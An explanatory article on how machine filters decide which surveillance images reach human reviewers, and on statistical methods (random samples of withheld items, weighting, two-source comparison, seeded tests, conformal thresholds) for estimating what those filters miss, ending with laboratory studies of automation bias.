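# Human review of machine-filtered surveillance imagery and what reviewers never see

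## How a filter decides which images reach a person

Cameras, drones and satellites record so much that software increasingly processes the recordings before any person sees them. This software, called a *filter*, selects the images, clips or sensor readings that seem relevant to a task and sends them to a *reviewer*, who may be an intelligence analyst, a camera operator, a screener or a police officer. Material the filter forwards is *flagged*, and the rest is *withheld*, whether or not a copy is kept.

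A filter can make two kinds of error. It can flag an irrelevant image, a *false alarm*, which reviewers routinely recognise and dismiss. It can also withhold a relevant image, a *miss*, which reviewers cannot correct because they never see it.

Organisations accept that risk because they cannot watch everything they record. Pinson (2019), of the US government's Institute for Telecommunication Sciences, drew on interviews with more than 100 first responders. Officers estimated that nobody ever views 95% of the video they collect from shops, homes and other places connected with a crime, though this is an impression from unstructured interviews, not a measurement. Similarly, NCJA's *Can AI Help Analyze Stockpile of Police Body Cam Footage*, which summarises reporting by ProPublica, describes most body-camera video as stored and never seen. Axon, the largest American supplier of police cameras,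 held about 6 terabytes of footage in 2016 and has since held more than 100 petabytes. In the military, Allen (2017) wrote, a team of analysts working around the clock could analyse only a fraction of one drone's output. That excess of footage led to Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for applying machine learning to drone video. Pierson (2026) writes in *Sensing the Threat* that a day's imagery now exceeds what the whole Cold War enterprise processed in a year, and that American analysts still scan much of it by hand.

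So the alternative to a filter is seldom a person who watches everything. Mostly it is footage that nobody opens.

### From the camera to the reviewer

A clip of a man climbing a car park fence at night can be lost at almost every step between the lens and the reviewer.

A camera has to record someone before a reviewer can see him. Pinson notes that installers usually mount cameras eight feet up or higher, so many record the tops of heads, and some record nothing because the disk is full. Software has also begun to steer cameras. *Thinking with Cameras* (2026) presents a vision-language model, which takes in pictures and text together and chooses at each step how the camera should move or zoom to answer a user's question. If it turns the camera towards the gate and the fence leaves the picture, no later stage can examine the fence. Some aircraft already carry commercial software that steers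 sensors. In Burgess's (2026) interview, *Overwatch Imaging's ASO Software Integrates AI with Sensors*, the founder of Overwatch Imaging described a small computer between sensor and crew that controls the sensor and sends alerts when there is something to see. He also said that the US Navy sometimes does not collect data because it knows it cannot look at it. His company sells a remedy for this, which is a reason for some caution about the claim.

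Next the device reduces the imagery it has captured. A settings table on DagsHub, a site that hosts machine-learning projects, lists options for YOLO, a widely used object detector. One option skips frames. By default, YOLO drops old frames of live video when new ones arrive and reports at most 300 objects per image. An example in the documentation from Ultralytics, which publishes YOLO, sets the image size to 320 pixels. This shrinks a frame 1,920 pixels wide sixfold, so a distant figure 60 pixels tall becomes 10 pixels tall.

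Filtering can matter more on an aircraft or satellite, because the machine may send down its conclusions without the pictures. *How Silicon Valley Is Helping the Pentagon Automate Finding Targets*, a 2022 article on Military.com, describes a US Air Force contract for target-recognition software that would run on board as much as possible. A person would stay involved but could at best approve the algorithm's assessment, without being able to review the data behind it.

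In the detection step, the model compares what is left with the patterns it has learned and attaches a score, often between 0 and 1. The score may not be the chance that the model is right, though people tend to read it that way. The same article relays an Air Force general's account of a system trained on a missile seen from one angle. When shown the missile from another angle, the system identified it correctly 25% of the time while reporting 90% confidence.

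The *threshold* is the score above which the filter flags an item. If the image of the man on the fence scores 0.24 and the threshold is 0.25, the filter withholds it. Lowering the threshold enough to flag his image would also flag every image of a cat or swaying branch with the same score.

In *VESSI*, Cavasin, Tedeschi and colleagues (2026) show how a filter that passes fewer irrelevant frames can also miss most of the relevant ones. Their pipeline takes one frame a second from surveillance video, asks a model a yes-or-no question about it ("Do you see an act of fighting in the frame?") and saves the frame for human review only if the answer is yes and the model's confidence clears a threshold. They tested four models and checked the answers by hand on 5,909 frames from 65 crime videos. The most selective model answered yes for 25% of the frames that visibly showed the crime and 6% of those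 that did not. The least selective answered yes for 95% of the frames that showed the crime and 82% of those that did not. These figures illustrate the trade-off but are weak evidence of current ability, because the models were small and well behind the best of 2026. They also compare different models rather than different settings of one model. The percentages describe the answers before the threshold was applied, which could only remove more frames. In these experiments, the threshold was the tenth-highest confidence among each model's yes answers, which fixes the length of the shortlist whatever the footage contains.

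That design loses relevant images without reviewers knowing, both because it checks only sampled frames and because an "uncertain" answer triggers no alert. The most selective model flagged at least one frame in 87% of the robbery videos but in only 23% of the shooting videos, perhaps partly because a muzzle flash ends long before the next sampled frame. Under one wording of the question, a model called LLaVA answered "uncertain" for 80% of the frames and found 17% of the relevant ones, compared with an average of 41% across three wordings. *LLM4SCREENLIT* (Madeyski, Kitchenham and Shepperd, 2025), a paper on models that screen research papers, recommends sending whatever a model cannot classify back to a person.

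Flagged clips wait in a queue, and a busy reviewer may not reach them all. Meanwhile, the storage system deletes video on its own schedule. Pinson found that older systems keep video for a day, three days or a week. Footage of the man who scored 0.24 may be deleted before anyone reports a stolen car.

### What the reviewer can still reach

Filters come in four designs that differ in what images people can still open after filtering. This difference matters most to anyone who wants to check a filter.

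Some filters only add *cues*, which are boxes, arrows or alerts that direct the reviewer's attention to part of the feed. The reviewer still sees the whole feed, so a man on a fence appears on the screen even if the filter draws no box around him.

Other filters rank all the images, likeliest first, and the reviewer works down the list until time runs out. The reviewer could open any image, but one in position 4,000 is effectively out of reach. Police search tools can feel much like this in use. Bloomberg Law's *Controversial Surveillance Startup Flock Adds AI to Police Tech* (2025) reports that Flock Safety, an American company that sells number-plate readers and cameras to police, launched a tool that finds "a few dozen relevant images" in seconds.

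A third design withholds items but stores them. The VESSI pipeline, for example, shortlists a few frames but logs the model's answer for every frame it examined, including rejected ones, so an auditor with the source video could go back through them. Storage can be brief, however. New Zealand's average-speed cameras keep pictures for three days if the vehicle was not speeding, according to NZTA's *Information our safety cameras capture*. Those pictures are sorted by a simple speed rule rather than machine learning, but an auditor of a learned filter could face a similar deadline.

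The last design deletes the images it filters out. In New South Wales, roadside cameras photograph passing vehicles, and software looks for drivers holding phones and people wearing seatbelts incorrectly. The system sends suspected offences to a human reviewer and, within an hour, deletes images that show no offence, according to WhichCar, an Australian motoring site. There is good reason to delete them, since most of the people photographed have done nothing wrong, and the Information and Privacy Commission NSW lists minimal retention of images among the safeguards that the state's Privacy Commissioner advised.

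Nobody can go back and check images that a filter has deleted. With a filter that only marks, ranks or stores material, an inspector can pull out what no reviewer looked at and see whether the filter judged it correctly. In New South Wales, images the software does not flag are gone within an hour, so nobody can then tell a driver whose phone it missed from one with both hands on the wheel. Any check has to happen before the deletion or on separate test images. WhichCar reports that the state's transport agency has also proposed dropping the human check on flagged images. The first person to examine a false alarm would then be the driver who received the fine.

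### Fixed categories and written requests

Someone also has to tell the filter what counts as relevant, and in older systems the developer does most of this in advance. *Machine Surveillance is Being Super-Charged by Large AI Models* (Stanley, 2025), written for the American Civil Liberties Union, describes detectors that can find only the narrow set of objects their makers laboriously trained them to find. The digital-rights group EFF obtained the manual for one such product, BriefCam, which police use to search hours of footage from many cameras. BriefCam lets an officer narrow a search by the colour and length of clothing. It also sorts people into "man", "woman" and "child", so a search for a child will miss a teenager whom the software files under "man".

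Vision-language models accept requests in ordinary words. In Stanley's example, a model that has never been shown a picture of a zebra may still find one, because its training text described a zebra as like a horse with stripes. In early 2025, searching this way already cost only about ten cents per hour of video. Police have adopted the method. 404 Media's *How Cops Use Flock to Track People, Not Cars* found searches such as "person on skateboard", some across many hundreds of cameras. According to TechRadar's *Flock's AI search tool for police officers has been reverse engineered*, which recounts a WIRED investigation, Flock's software also has a watch list that monitors part of a city until someone who fits a written description appears.

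A filter that takes a written prompt can still be limited to a fixed list of categories. *Evaluation of Vision-LLMs in Surveillance Video* (2025) includes a prompt that gives the model 14 classes and tells it to choose the most likely one. One class is "Normal", and the other 13 are crimes or incidents such as arson and road accidents, none of which fits a man who collapses with a heart attack.

Even a free-form search finds only what somebody thought to ask for. Suppose a detective investigating a theft from a building site searches for "person wearing orange vest and construction hat", one of the real searches 404 Media found. The software returns people in vests and hats. A clip of the eventual suspect across town at the same hour, bareheaded and in a grey jacket, would clear him, but it doesn't match the search. Likewise, a search of aerial video for a truck may return the truck and leave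 out the children who were playing near it a minute earlier. The tools can often find such things on request. One of Flock's prompts looks for likely witnesses, according to The Next Web's *Flock built an AI tool that lets police search for people*, but an officer has to enter it. A test of the filter would not count any of these omissions as errors, because the request determined what was relevant.

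Some products try to learn what is usual in a scene so that nobody has to name the events to flag beforehand. EFF describes software from Avigilon, another camera company, that analyzes a scene for a week or two and then flags unusual motion or activity. Such software will still not flag an event that looks ordinary.

### Ten thousand clips

Once someone has decided what is relevant, the filter's errors can be counted. In a hypothetical set of 10,000 clips, 20 are relevant and the filter flags 300.

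| | Relevant | Irrelevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 284 | 300 |
| Withheld | 4 | 9,696 | 9,700 |
| Total | 20 | 9,980 | 10,000 |

*Prevalence*, the share of all clips that are relevant, is 20 in 10,000, or 0.2%. *Precision*, the share of flagged clips that are relevant, is 16 in 300, or 5.3%. *Recall*, the share of relevant clips that the filter flagged, is 16 in 20, or 80%. The *elusion rate*, the share of withheld clips that are relevant, is 4 in 9,700, or 0.04%. The last term comes from legal document review, where lawyers use it to test the documents their software has set aside. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* discusses its weaknesses.

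Overall accuracy, the share of all clips that the filter sorted correctly, is 97.1% in the invented example, but a filter that flagged nothing would score 99.8%. The same problem occurs with real models. Madeyski and colleagues re-examined results in which a model had rejected all 4,496 research papers it was given. It scored 96.17% for accuracy but missed all 172 relevant papers. Another model found 82 of them but scored lower, at 91.8%. A low elusion rate can mislead in the same way. In the invented example, the filter that flags nothing has an elusion rate of only 0.2%.

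The reviewer sees the 284 false alarms but none of the four misses. Precision is the only one of these measures that the reviewer can calculate from their own work. The others depend on the number of misses, which someone has to estimate by sampling the withheld clips, planting test items or finding an outside record.

Reviewers see a filter's false alarms but not the relevant images it misses, so whoever tunes the filter is under more pressure to reduce false alarms. For example, if reviewers complain, the operator might raise the threshold so that the filter flags 150 clips, 12 of them relevant. Precision rises to 8% and false alarms fall by half, to 138. Reviewers notice this improvement, but they can't tell that recall has dropped to 60% because they never see the missed clips. User feedback has the same limitation. According to TechRadar, Flock lets officers rate search results for relevance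 and refines the page accordingly, but officers can rate only the results the search returned.

The filter is still useful. A reviewer with time for 300 clips would find 16 of the 20 relevant ones with the filter, but could expect to find fewer than one by picking clips at random.

Reviewers also miss relevant clips that are on their screens. The US Justice Department has said that attention to surveillance screens fades after about 20 minutes, the NZ Herald reports, and the 16 relevant clips here are mixed with 284 false alarms. If the reviewer misses two of the 16, filter and reviewer together find 14 of the 20 relevant clips, or 70%. A second reviewer who goes through the same 300 clips may well catch those two, but can't catch the four that the filter didn't pass on.

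## How the number of missed items can be estimated

### What the reviewers' records leave out

In the invented set of 10,000 clips, reviewers opened 300 and found 16 relevant ones. Recall is 80% if the 9,700 unopened clips contain four more relevant ones, but under 4% if they contain 400 more, and the reviewers' records would be the same in either case.

To put a useful upper limit on the number of missed items, people have to look at some of the items the filter withheld. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proved that no statistical procedure can set such a limit from flagged items alone, no matter how many of them people check.

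Medical researchers call the resulting error *verification bias*. Patients usually have a biopsy or another definitive test only if their screening test is positive. As *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains, a study that verifies only the positive results will overestimate the test's sensitivity, the medical term for recall.

Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give a worked example. A scan looks abnormal in 100 of 500 patients. Doctors biopsy 75 of those 100 and find cancer in 50. They also biopsy 40 of the 400 patients with normal scans and find cancer in five. Among the biopsied patients, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. But doctors biopsied three-quarters of the patients with abnormal scans and only a tenth of the others. Scaling each group up to its full size gives about 67 cancers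 among the abnormal scans and 50 among the normal ones, so the scan caught about 67 of 117, or 57%.

In machine learning, the same difficulty is called the *selective labels problem*: outcomes are known only for cases that an earlier decision let through. *The Selective Labels Problem* gives the example of bail, where a court learns whether a defendant would fail to appear only if the judge releases them. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) recalls meeting the problem while advising a small-loans company. The company had repayment records for people whom a loan officer approved and a model would have refused, but not for people whom the officer refused and the model would have approved, because they never received loans.

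An agency that wants to replace its filter also doesn't know how many relevant clips were withheld. Suppose the new filter flags 14 of the 16 relevant clips that the old one found, plus 100 clips that the old one withheld. The agency knows that the new filter misses two relevant clips, but nobody has reviewed the other 100, so the new filter might find anywhere from 14 to 114 relevant clips in all. D'Amour explains that without further assumptions an evaluator can calculate only these two extremes. Testing the new filter only on the clips reviewed under the old one would be unfair, because the old filter found every relevant clip in that set by construction and the new one could at best tie.

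### Retraining on reviewed items

Developers often retrain a filter on reviewers' decisions, which can preserve a blind spot. If a filter withholds nearly every clip of a person crawling, reviewers label hardly any such clips, and the next version has almost no examples to learn from. If the developer also treats unreviewed clips as irrelevant, the next version learns to classify crawling people as irrelevant.

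*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives an extreme example of what can happen when a model is retrained only on the items it accepts. Every item in the example is good, so the model should accept them all. One item in ten has a certain feature, and a single number in the model sets how strongly it favours that feature. Training on labels for all the items sets the number to zero, and the model accepts everything. But if the model starts out favouring the feature even slightly, it accepts only items that have it. All of those are good, and retraining on them pushes the number as high as it can go. The model keeps rejecting the other nine items in ten, while its record on accepted items stays perfect. The example is built to prove that the damage has no general limit, so it does not show how much damage is typical.

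In *PINSIEVE*, Gao, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a working system at Pinterest in which a model scores images for a type of low-quality content, lets low-scoring images pass without review and sends the rest to people. They replayed six months of data offline to compare ways of retraining the model. One test assumed that the lowest-scoring half of the images went unreviewed. A model retrained on a representative random sample of past items missed 16% of the relevant images, while one retrained on the existing model's recorded errors missed 72%. The recorded errors were unrepresentative because people had labelled most of the escalated images but only an audited sample of those that passed. Labels reach the developers of surveillance filters in the same way, although the content differs.

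### A random sample of withheld items

The most direct remedy is a *pass-through sample*: withheld items chosen at random and sent to reviewers anyway. Suppose reviewers look at n withheld items and find k relevant ones. The estimated elusion rate is k/n. Multiplying it by the number of withheld items, N, gives the estimated number of misses. If the reviewers also found F relevant items among the flagged material, then:

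estimated recall = F ÷ (F + N × k/n)

Relevant items are usually so rare among the withheld ones that k is zero, and the formula then gives a recall of 100%. Webber (2012) warns in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* that this impression of perfect recall is misleading. A difference of one item can also change the result substantially. In Cronin and Vickers's cancer example, five cancers among the 40 biopsied patients with normal scans give a corrected sensitivity of 57%. Two would give 77%, one would give 87%, and none would give 100%. They also cite a published study of a cervical cancer test that found no misses and reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%. A single miss would have reduced it to 70%.

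It is therefore safer to calculate how many misses could exist when a sample contains none. If a share e of the withheld items is relevant, the chance that n random picks contain no relevant item is (1 − e)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for e gives about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. By this *rule of three*, the elusion rate after a clean sample of n items is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. A clean sample of 300 clips from the invented set would put the limit at 1%, or 97 misses. With only 16 relevant clips found, recall could be as low as 14%, although it is actually 80%.

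Even if a random sample of rejected items contains no misses, the filter may still have missed many. *What Do We Expect from LLMs?* (2026), a literature survey of how researchers design tests of language models, reports a check of 200 records drawn at random from the 980,323 that an early screening stage had rejected. None was eligible. By the rule of three, up to 1.5% of the rejected records, or about 14,700, could still be eligible. The survey kept 14,767 papers, so the sample alone could not rule out that this stage had lost about as many eligible papers as the survey kept. The paper presents its counts as sample results, not as estimates of the total error.

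If the sample contains misses, the limit rises to about 4.7/n for one miss and 6.3/n for two. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), another literature review, found one wrongly excluded record in a sample of 207. That suggests about nine more among the 1,860 unchecked exclusions, but the 95% interval runs from roughly zero to 50.

Legal document review, where the term elusion rate comes from, has relied on such samples for years. According to *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021), the field developed "an odd fixation" on samples of 2,399 documents, enough to estimate elusion to within two percentage points at 95% confidence. In a rejected pile of a million documents, two percentage points is 20,000 documents. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) argues that quoting a margin of error this way makes recall estimates look much more exact than they are. Anthony and Salehzadeh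 Nobari give a similar warning about rare items. If 1% of all items are relevant and an audit shows that missed items make up no more than 0.5% of the total, recall might still be only 50%.

To rule out m misses among N withheld items, an auditor has to inspect on the order of N/m of them, even if the auditor chooses each item based on what the previous ones showed and also labels everything the filter flagged. Under the rule of three, a simple random sample needs 3N/m items, which is already close to the best possible without assumptions about where the misses are.

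### Queensland's totals as an illustration

In Queensland, software checks roadside camera photographs of drivers for phone and seatbelt offences. According to the Queensland Audit Office's *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (2025), the software made 208.4 million assessments in 2024 and passed 2.7 million of them to human reviewers. It therefore withheld the other 205.7 million. iTnews' *Qld AI traffic cameras flagged over missing ethical checks* reports that 114,000 fines followed.

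Suppose an inspector had drawn 3,000 of the withheld assessments at random and found no offence in any of them. The rule of three would put the elusion rate below 0.1%, but that could still mean up to about 205,700 missed offences among the 205.7 million withheld assessments. If the 114,000 fines are used as the number of offences found, recall could be as low as 114,000 ÷ (114,000 + 205,700), or 36%. The table repeats the calculation for other sample sizes.

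| Withheld items sampled, no offence found | Misses still possible (95% confidence) | Lowest possible recall |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 2,057,000 | 5% |
| 3,000 | 205,700 | 36% |
| 30,000 | 20,570 | 85% |
| 54,000 | about 11,400 | 91% |

The samples are invented, so the results don't estimate how well Queensland's system works. Assessments and fines are also different units. The Queensland Audit Office notes that one photograph can lead to more than one assessment, and a real offence doesn't always end in a fine.

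To limit the possible misses to a tenth of the number of fines, an inspector would need a sample of about 54,000 photographs with no offences in it. Reviewing them would add only 2% to the 2.7 million assessments that people reviewed that year, but finding no offences in a sample that size may be harder. If a filter missed 3,800 offences, its true recall would be about 97%, yet a sample of 54,000 would contain one of those misses on average, and at least one 63% of the time. A good filter would usually fail the test, so an inspector who wants to confirm good recall, and not just detect bad recall, needs a bigger sample.

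### What a sample assumes

These formulas hold only if every withheld item could have entered the sample, so an auditor of a system like the one in New South Wales would have to draw the sample before the software deletes anything. The items also have to come from the current version of the filter. If developers use a sample to adjust the filter, they need a new one to measure the result, because Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari's guarantees hold only if the filter and the audit rule are fixed before anyone looks at the labels.

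Checking an estimate repeatedly and stopping the first time it reaches a target also biases the estimate. Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021), in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*, studied legal teams that do this with recall, estimating it after each batch of documents. They give a simple case in which every document is relevant and the target is 50%. The team sets aside a random sample of ten documents and stops once the review has reached five of them. On average, the review will have found only about 45% of all the documents by then. The shortfall arises because the team has many opportunities to stop on an estimate that is too high by chance. Lewis and colleagues note that courts have sanctioned parties who missed their stated targets.

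The people who read the sample also make mistakes. In *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026), two readers judging whether job adverts offered remote work agreed on only 67% to 73% of them before discussing their differences. In an earlier round, a reader could see the salaries, and the answers tracked pay about three times as steeply as when the salaries were hidden. Knowing that the filter rejected a clip might sway a reader in the same way, so it makes sense to mix the sample with flagged clips and hide which are which.

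Suppose one withheld clip in 2,500 is relevant, as in the invented set, and a reader wrongly calls one clip in 500 relevant. The reader will report about five false misses for every real one. Checking each reported miss a second time would correct most of these errors. A reader who goes too quickly and overlooks a third of the relevant clips in the sample will underestimate the misses by a third. This can happen if reviewers study flagged clips closely and only glance at the sample. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes the same problem in medicine, where a screening test looks more accurate than it is because patients with positive results get a better definitive test than everyone else.

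An audit can also show what kind of item the filter misses. In the study of job adverts, the model found only 45% of the remote jobs. A check of adverts it had not flagged showed that many listed only a country as their location, a pattern that could not have been found from the flagged adverts. Adding one rule that treated country-only adverts as remote raised recall to 72%.

### Sampling by score

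Most withheld clips have scores near zero, so a simple random sample consists largely of footage of empty car parks. Auditors can save effort by sampling more heavily just below the threshold, where misses are probably more common. They give each withheld clip a known probability q of entering the sample, then correct for the uneven sampling by counting each relevant clip they find as 1/q clips, so one with a 1-in-20 chance of selection counts as 20.

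estimated misses = the sum of 1/q over all relevant items in the sample

This is *inverse-probability weighting*. The estimate is right on average if the auditor records every q correctly and no relevant item had a q of zero.

In the invented set, suppose that three of the four missed clips are among 700 that scored just below the threshold, and the fourth is among 9,000 that scored near zero. An auditor samples half of the first group and a twentieth of the second, 800 clips in all. To correct for the different sampling rates, each miss found in the first group counts as 2 and each found in the second counts as 20. The average estimate is then 3 × ½ × 2 + 1 × ¹⁄₂₀ × 20 = 4, the true number. But in 19 audits out of 20 the sample doesn't include the low-scoring miss, which then adds nothing to the estimate, and in the other audit it adds 20. The correction removes the bias but makes the estimate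 vary widely between audits.

An auditor who ignores the low-scoring group gets an estimate that varies less but is too low. It averages three misses instead of four, and extra sampling near the threshold cannot reveal the fourth. The error is small with only one such clip, but it could be much larger if the filter gives very low scores to a whole class of relevant items, because the auditor would sample none of them.

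*Auditing Quality Filters for Long-Tail Human Data Curation* (Agarwal, Chandra Sekar and Vemula, 2026) reports signs of such a class in images from construction sites. The software it audits detects people, estimates the positions of their joints, and discards examples where confidence in those estimates is low. Workers who were kneeling or bending seemed to pass this filter less often than others. Four methods of identifying those postures gave estimates of their pass rate ranging from 26% to 66% of the rate for everyone else. The size of the gap is uncertain because nobody had checked the rejected workers' postures by hand, so the paper recommends labelling a sample of both accepted and rejected examples. The audit also leaves out any workers the software never detected.

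Gao and colleagues use inverse-probability weights at Pinterest, where the system logs each image's audit probability and score. They also cap extreme weights. Capping makes the estimate more stable but can make it too low, because auditors rarely see the images with the largest weights.

Two recent reviews of scientific literature sampled some groups of rejected records more heavily than others. For *Anthropogenic Heat in Urban Climate Systems* (2026), a language model rejected 2,343 papers, reporting either high or medium confidence in each rejection. The researchers sampled the medium-confidence rejections more heavily. None of the 90 high-confidence rejections in the sample was relevant. Nine of the 60 medium-confidence ones looked as if they might be, but a full reading ruled them out. The researchers were still concerned, so they checked all the remaining medium-confidence rejections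 and found 12 relevant papers that the sample had not revealed. They accepted the high-confidence rejections without further review, although by the rule of three, up to 3.3% of them could be relevant even though the sample of 90 contained none.

For *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* (2026), a second reader checked 122 of 591 excluded records, including at least two from each of 41 exclusion categories. Because this over-represented small categories, the researchers weighted each category's result by its true size. They estimated that 4.5% of the exclusions were wrong (95% interval 0.7% to 8.4%) and that screening recall was 98.6%. They note that these estimates cover only records their searches had returned. Similarly, a sample of withheld footage can reveal what the filter missed, but not events that were never recorded because they happened behind the camera or after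 the disk was full.

### Comparing two sources

Misses can also be estimated without opening the withheld pile if another source independently records the same kind of event. Suppose that last month the filter found 80 relevant events and reports from the public recorded 50, with 40 events appearing in both.

The filter found 40 of the 50 reported events, or 80%. If it also found 80% of all events, and it found 80 events altogether, then there were about 100 in total. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by marking some animals and counting how many of them turn up in a second catch.

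estimated total = found by filter × found by other source ÷ found by both = 80 × 50 ÷ 40 = 100

The two sources together recorded 90 different events, so about ten escaped both.

The calculation assumes that an event the filter caught was no more likely to appear in the second source than one it missed. It also assumes that both sources cover the same place and period, and that their records are matched correctly. If a clerk fails to recognise that a report and a clip concern the same event, the count of overlapping events will be too low, and so will the estimate of recall.

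Dependence between the sources usually causes a larger error. Suppose there were actually 200 events, 100 in daylight and 100 in the dark. The filter finds 80 of the daylight events, the public reports 50 of them, and 40 are in both. Neither source records any of the events in the dark. The counts are still 80, 50 and 40, so the formula still gives 100 events and 80% recall, but actual recall is 40%. When the same conditions make an event easier for both sources to detect, the overlap is too large and the estimate of recall is too high. If guards instead patrol mainly where the cameras work badly, their reports will contain unusually many events that the filter missed, and the estimate of recall will be too low.

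The filter can create the dependence itself, as on Wikipedia. A model called ORES scores edits for likely vandalism, and editors undo bad edits whether or not ORES flagged them. *ORES-Inspect* (Levonian, Hagen and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that lists edits ORES judged harmless but editors reversed. The tool draws on 35.6 million edits from 2019 and finds likely misses far more efficiently than random sampling. But editors use the scores to decide what to inspect, so a flagged edit is more likely to be undone. The overlap between ORES's flags and the editors' reversals is therefore partly caused by ORES, and a recall figure calculated from it would be too high. Police reports would have the same defect if a camera system first brought the incidents to officers' attention.

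Running a second model over the footage may reveal little about what the first one missed. *TensorBound* (Li, Sha and Chen, 2026) used two model reviews to screen 7,509 bug reports and security records. Neither review had access to the other's answers, but both used the same prompt and written criteria, so they could easily overlook the same records. People therefore reviewed a sample of the records the models had excluded.

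*Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) gives some idea of how much sources overlap. It compared nine sets of screening decisions, some made by people and some by language models, on 316 records known to be eligible. All nine sets included 84 of the records, and eight of the nine included another 91. Only seven records appeared in a single set, which was always one made by people. These results come from one review of one difficult subject, and newer models may do better. The paper also acknowledges a limit that more sources of the same kind can't remove. Somebody had to find a record for it to count among the 316, so the comparison can't show how many records every source missed.

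### Planting known items

In a *seeded test*, an inspector puts known relevant items into the feed and counts how many the filter flags. If it flags 45 of 60 planted clips, its recall on those clips is 75%. If it flags all 60, the rule of three applies again, and its recall on clips of that kind is at least 95%, with 95% confidence.

The main advantage of planted clips is that the test needs far fewer items. Sixty are enough for that result, however rare real events are, whereas a random sample of withheld items might need tens of thousands. Planted clips can also test the reviewer. If the filter flags 45 of the 60 and the reviewer recognises 40 of those, the inspector knows that the filter missed 15 and the reviewer missed 5.

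A test with planted clips measures how well the filter finds real events only if the planted events resemble them, and planted events are often easier to detect. An inspector needs clips whose content is beyond dispute, and so tends to choose ones that show the event plainly. Suppose that 60% of real events are easy to detect and 40% are hard, and that the filter finds 95% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones. Its true recall is 69%. If nine in ten planted clips are easy, the test will estimate recall at about 89%. The inspector could correct for this by giving the hard clips more weight, but would have to know what share of real events is hard, and many of the hard ones are in clips the filter withheld.

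The archive of successful detections is the most convenient source of test clips but one of the worst, because the filter flagged every clip in it and will probably do so again. Clips that developers used to train the filter raise its score for a similar reason. Clips inserted into video that the camera has already recorded and compressed also skip some of the stages at which a real event can be lost.

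Inspectors can stage events with actors or generate them by computer, but the results may then depend on details unrelated to real events. Agarwal and colleagues rendered 200 building-site scenes and measured how many of the 968 people in them a detector found. Replacing the simulated figures with different ones, standing in the same places, raised recall by about 17 percentage points. Putting those new figures into kneeling, bending and other postures from real footage lowered it by about 17 points. The choice of artificial figure therefore mattered as much as posture, which the experiment set out to study. The detector had been trained on only 200 images from building sites, and a stronger one might be less affected by such changes.

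Artificial items can also be harder to detect than real ones. The same detector found 87.5% of the people in a set of real photographs but only 55% of the new standing figures. An inspector therefore can't assume that seeded tests always overestimate recall or always underestimate it. These tests are better for showing that a filter fails on a particular kind of event, or that it got worse after an update, than for estimating its recall across all the imagery it processes.

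### Thresholds that come with a guarantee

The methods so far measure recall after someone has set the threshold. *Conformal risk control*, one of the general techniques Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari build on, instead starts with the share of relevant items the operator will allow the filter to miss, and uses a set of labelled examples to determine the threshold.

Say the operator will accept missing 10%, and has 99 relevant clips that played no part in training. The filter scores all 99. The operator then picks the highest threshold at which:

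(calibration clips missed + 1) ÷ (calibration clips + 1) ≤ 10%

With 99 relevant clips, up to nine may fall below the threshold, since (9 + 1) ÷ (99 + 1) is exactly 10%. The added 1 stands for the next relevant clip, whose score is unknown. If that clip comes from the same conditions as the other 99, its score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so the chance that the filter misses it is at most 10%. The guarantee holds for any filter, but a bad one ends up with a very low threshold and gives reviewers many false alarms. With fewer than nine clips, even a threshold that misses none of them can't meet the 10% limit, so the operator has to flag everything.

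The 99 clips have to represent all relevant events, including those that the current filter misses. If the operator takes them from previously flagged material, they all scored above the old threshold, so the estimate won't account for relevant events that scored below it. To find suitable clips, someone has to search the withheld material or use an independent record, which the method seemed to make unnecessary.

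The guarantee also holds only on average. A filter that misses 2.5% of events by day and 40% by night misses 10% overall if a fifth of events happen at night. If half of them happen at night in winter, the same filter with the same threshold misses 21%. A new camera, a road diversion or a change in what people wear could have a similar effect. People may also adapt to the filter, in which case recall measured on earlier footage would be too high.

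Gao and colleagues tested a model on Pinterest data over successive months, again assuming that the lowest-scoring half of the images went unreviewed. Without retraining, the model missed 21.7% of the relevant images on average. Monthly retraining on a representative random sample cut that to 17.7%, and retraining on a more carefully chosen mixture cut it to 13.3%. Some of the gain may come from the extra training itself rather than from keeping up with new kinds of image. They could measure this only because people kept labelling a sample of the images that the model had let through. An operator who calibrates a threshold once and then stops sampling has no such labels, and would keep reporting the 10% through the winter.

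## Laboratory experiments on people guided by a detector

After a relevant image passes the detector's threshold, the detector still affects whether a reviewer notices what is in it. Psychologists have studied this effect since the 1990s with simulated battlefields, drone flights and mammograms. In most of their experiments, a machine adds cues to an image that remains fully visible. The results therefore apply more directly to filters that only mark the feed than to filters that withhold part of it.

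*Automation bias* means relying on a machine's output in place of one's own search or judgment. It can lead a reviewer to report a weapon because the software drew a box around an umbrella (an *error of commission*), or to overlook a real weapon because the software drew no box (an *error of omission*).

### What people overlook beside a cue

In *Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues*, Yeh, Wickens and Seagull (1998) had 16 people, eight of them military, search for camouflaged tanks, soldiers and land mines in hilly terrain displayed on the walls of a room. An arrow pointed them towards every tank but never towards a soldier. In about one search in ten, a nuclear device also lay within 15 degrees of the tank or soldier. The device stood out more than the other targets, and participants were told to report it before anything else.

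Participants found nearly all the tanks and soldiers, and found the tanks, which were marked by an arrow, much faster. But they reported the nuclear device 72% of the time when it was near an unmarked soldier and only 53% of the time when it was near a marked tank (p = 0.002). Each search ended once the participant reported a target, so someone who followed the arrow to the tank could finish without looking at the ground around it. A reviewer who deals with a flagged clip and opens the next one could similarly move on without examining the rest of the scene. The marked object was always a tank and the unmarked one always a soldier, so the arrow may not account for the whole difference.

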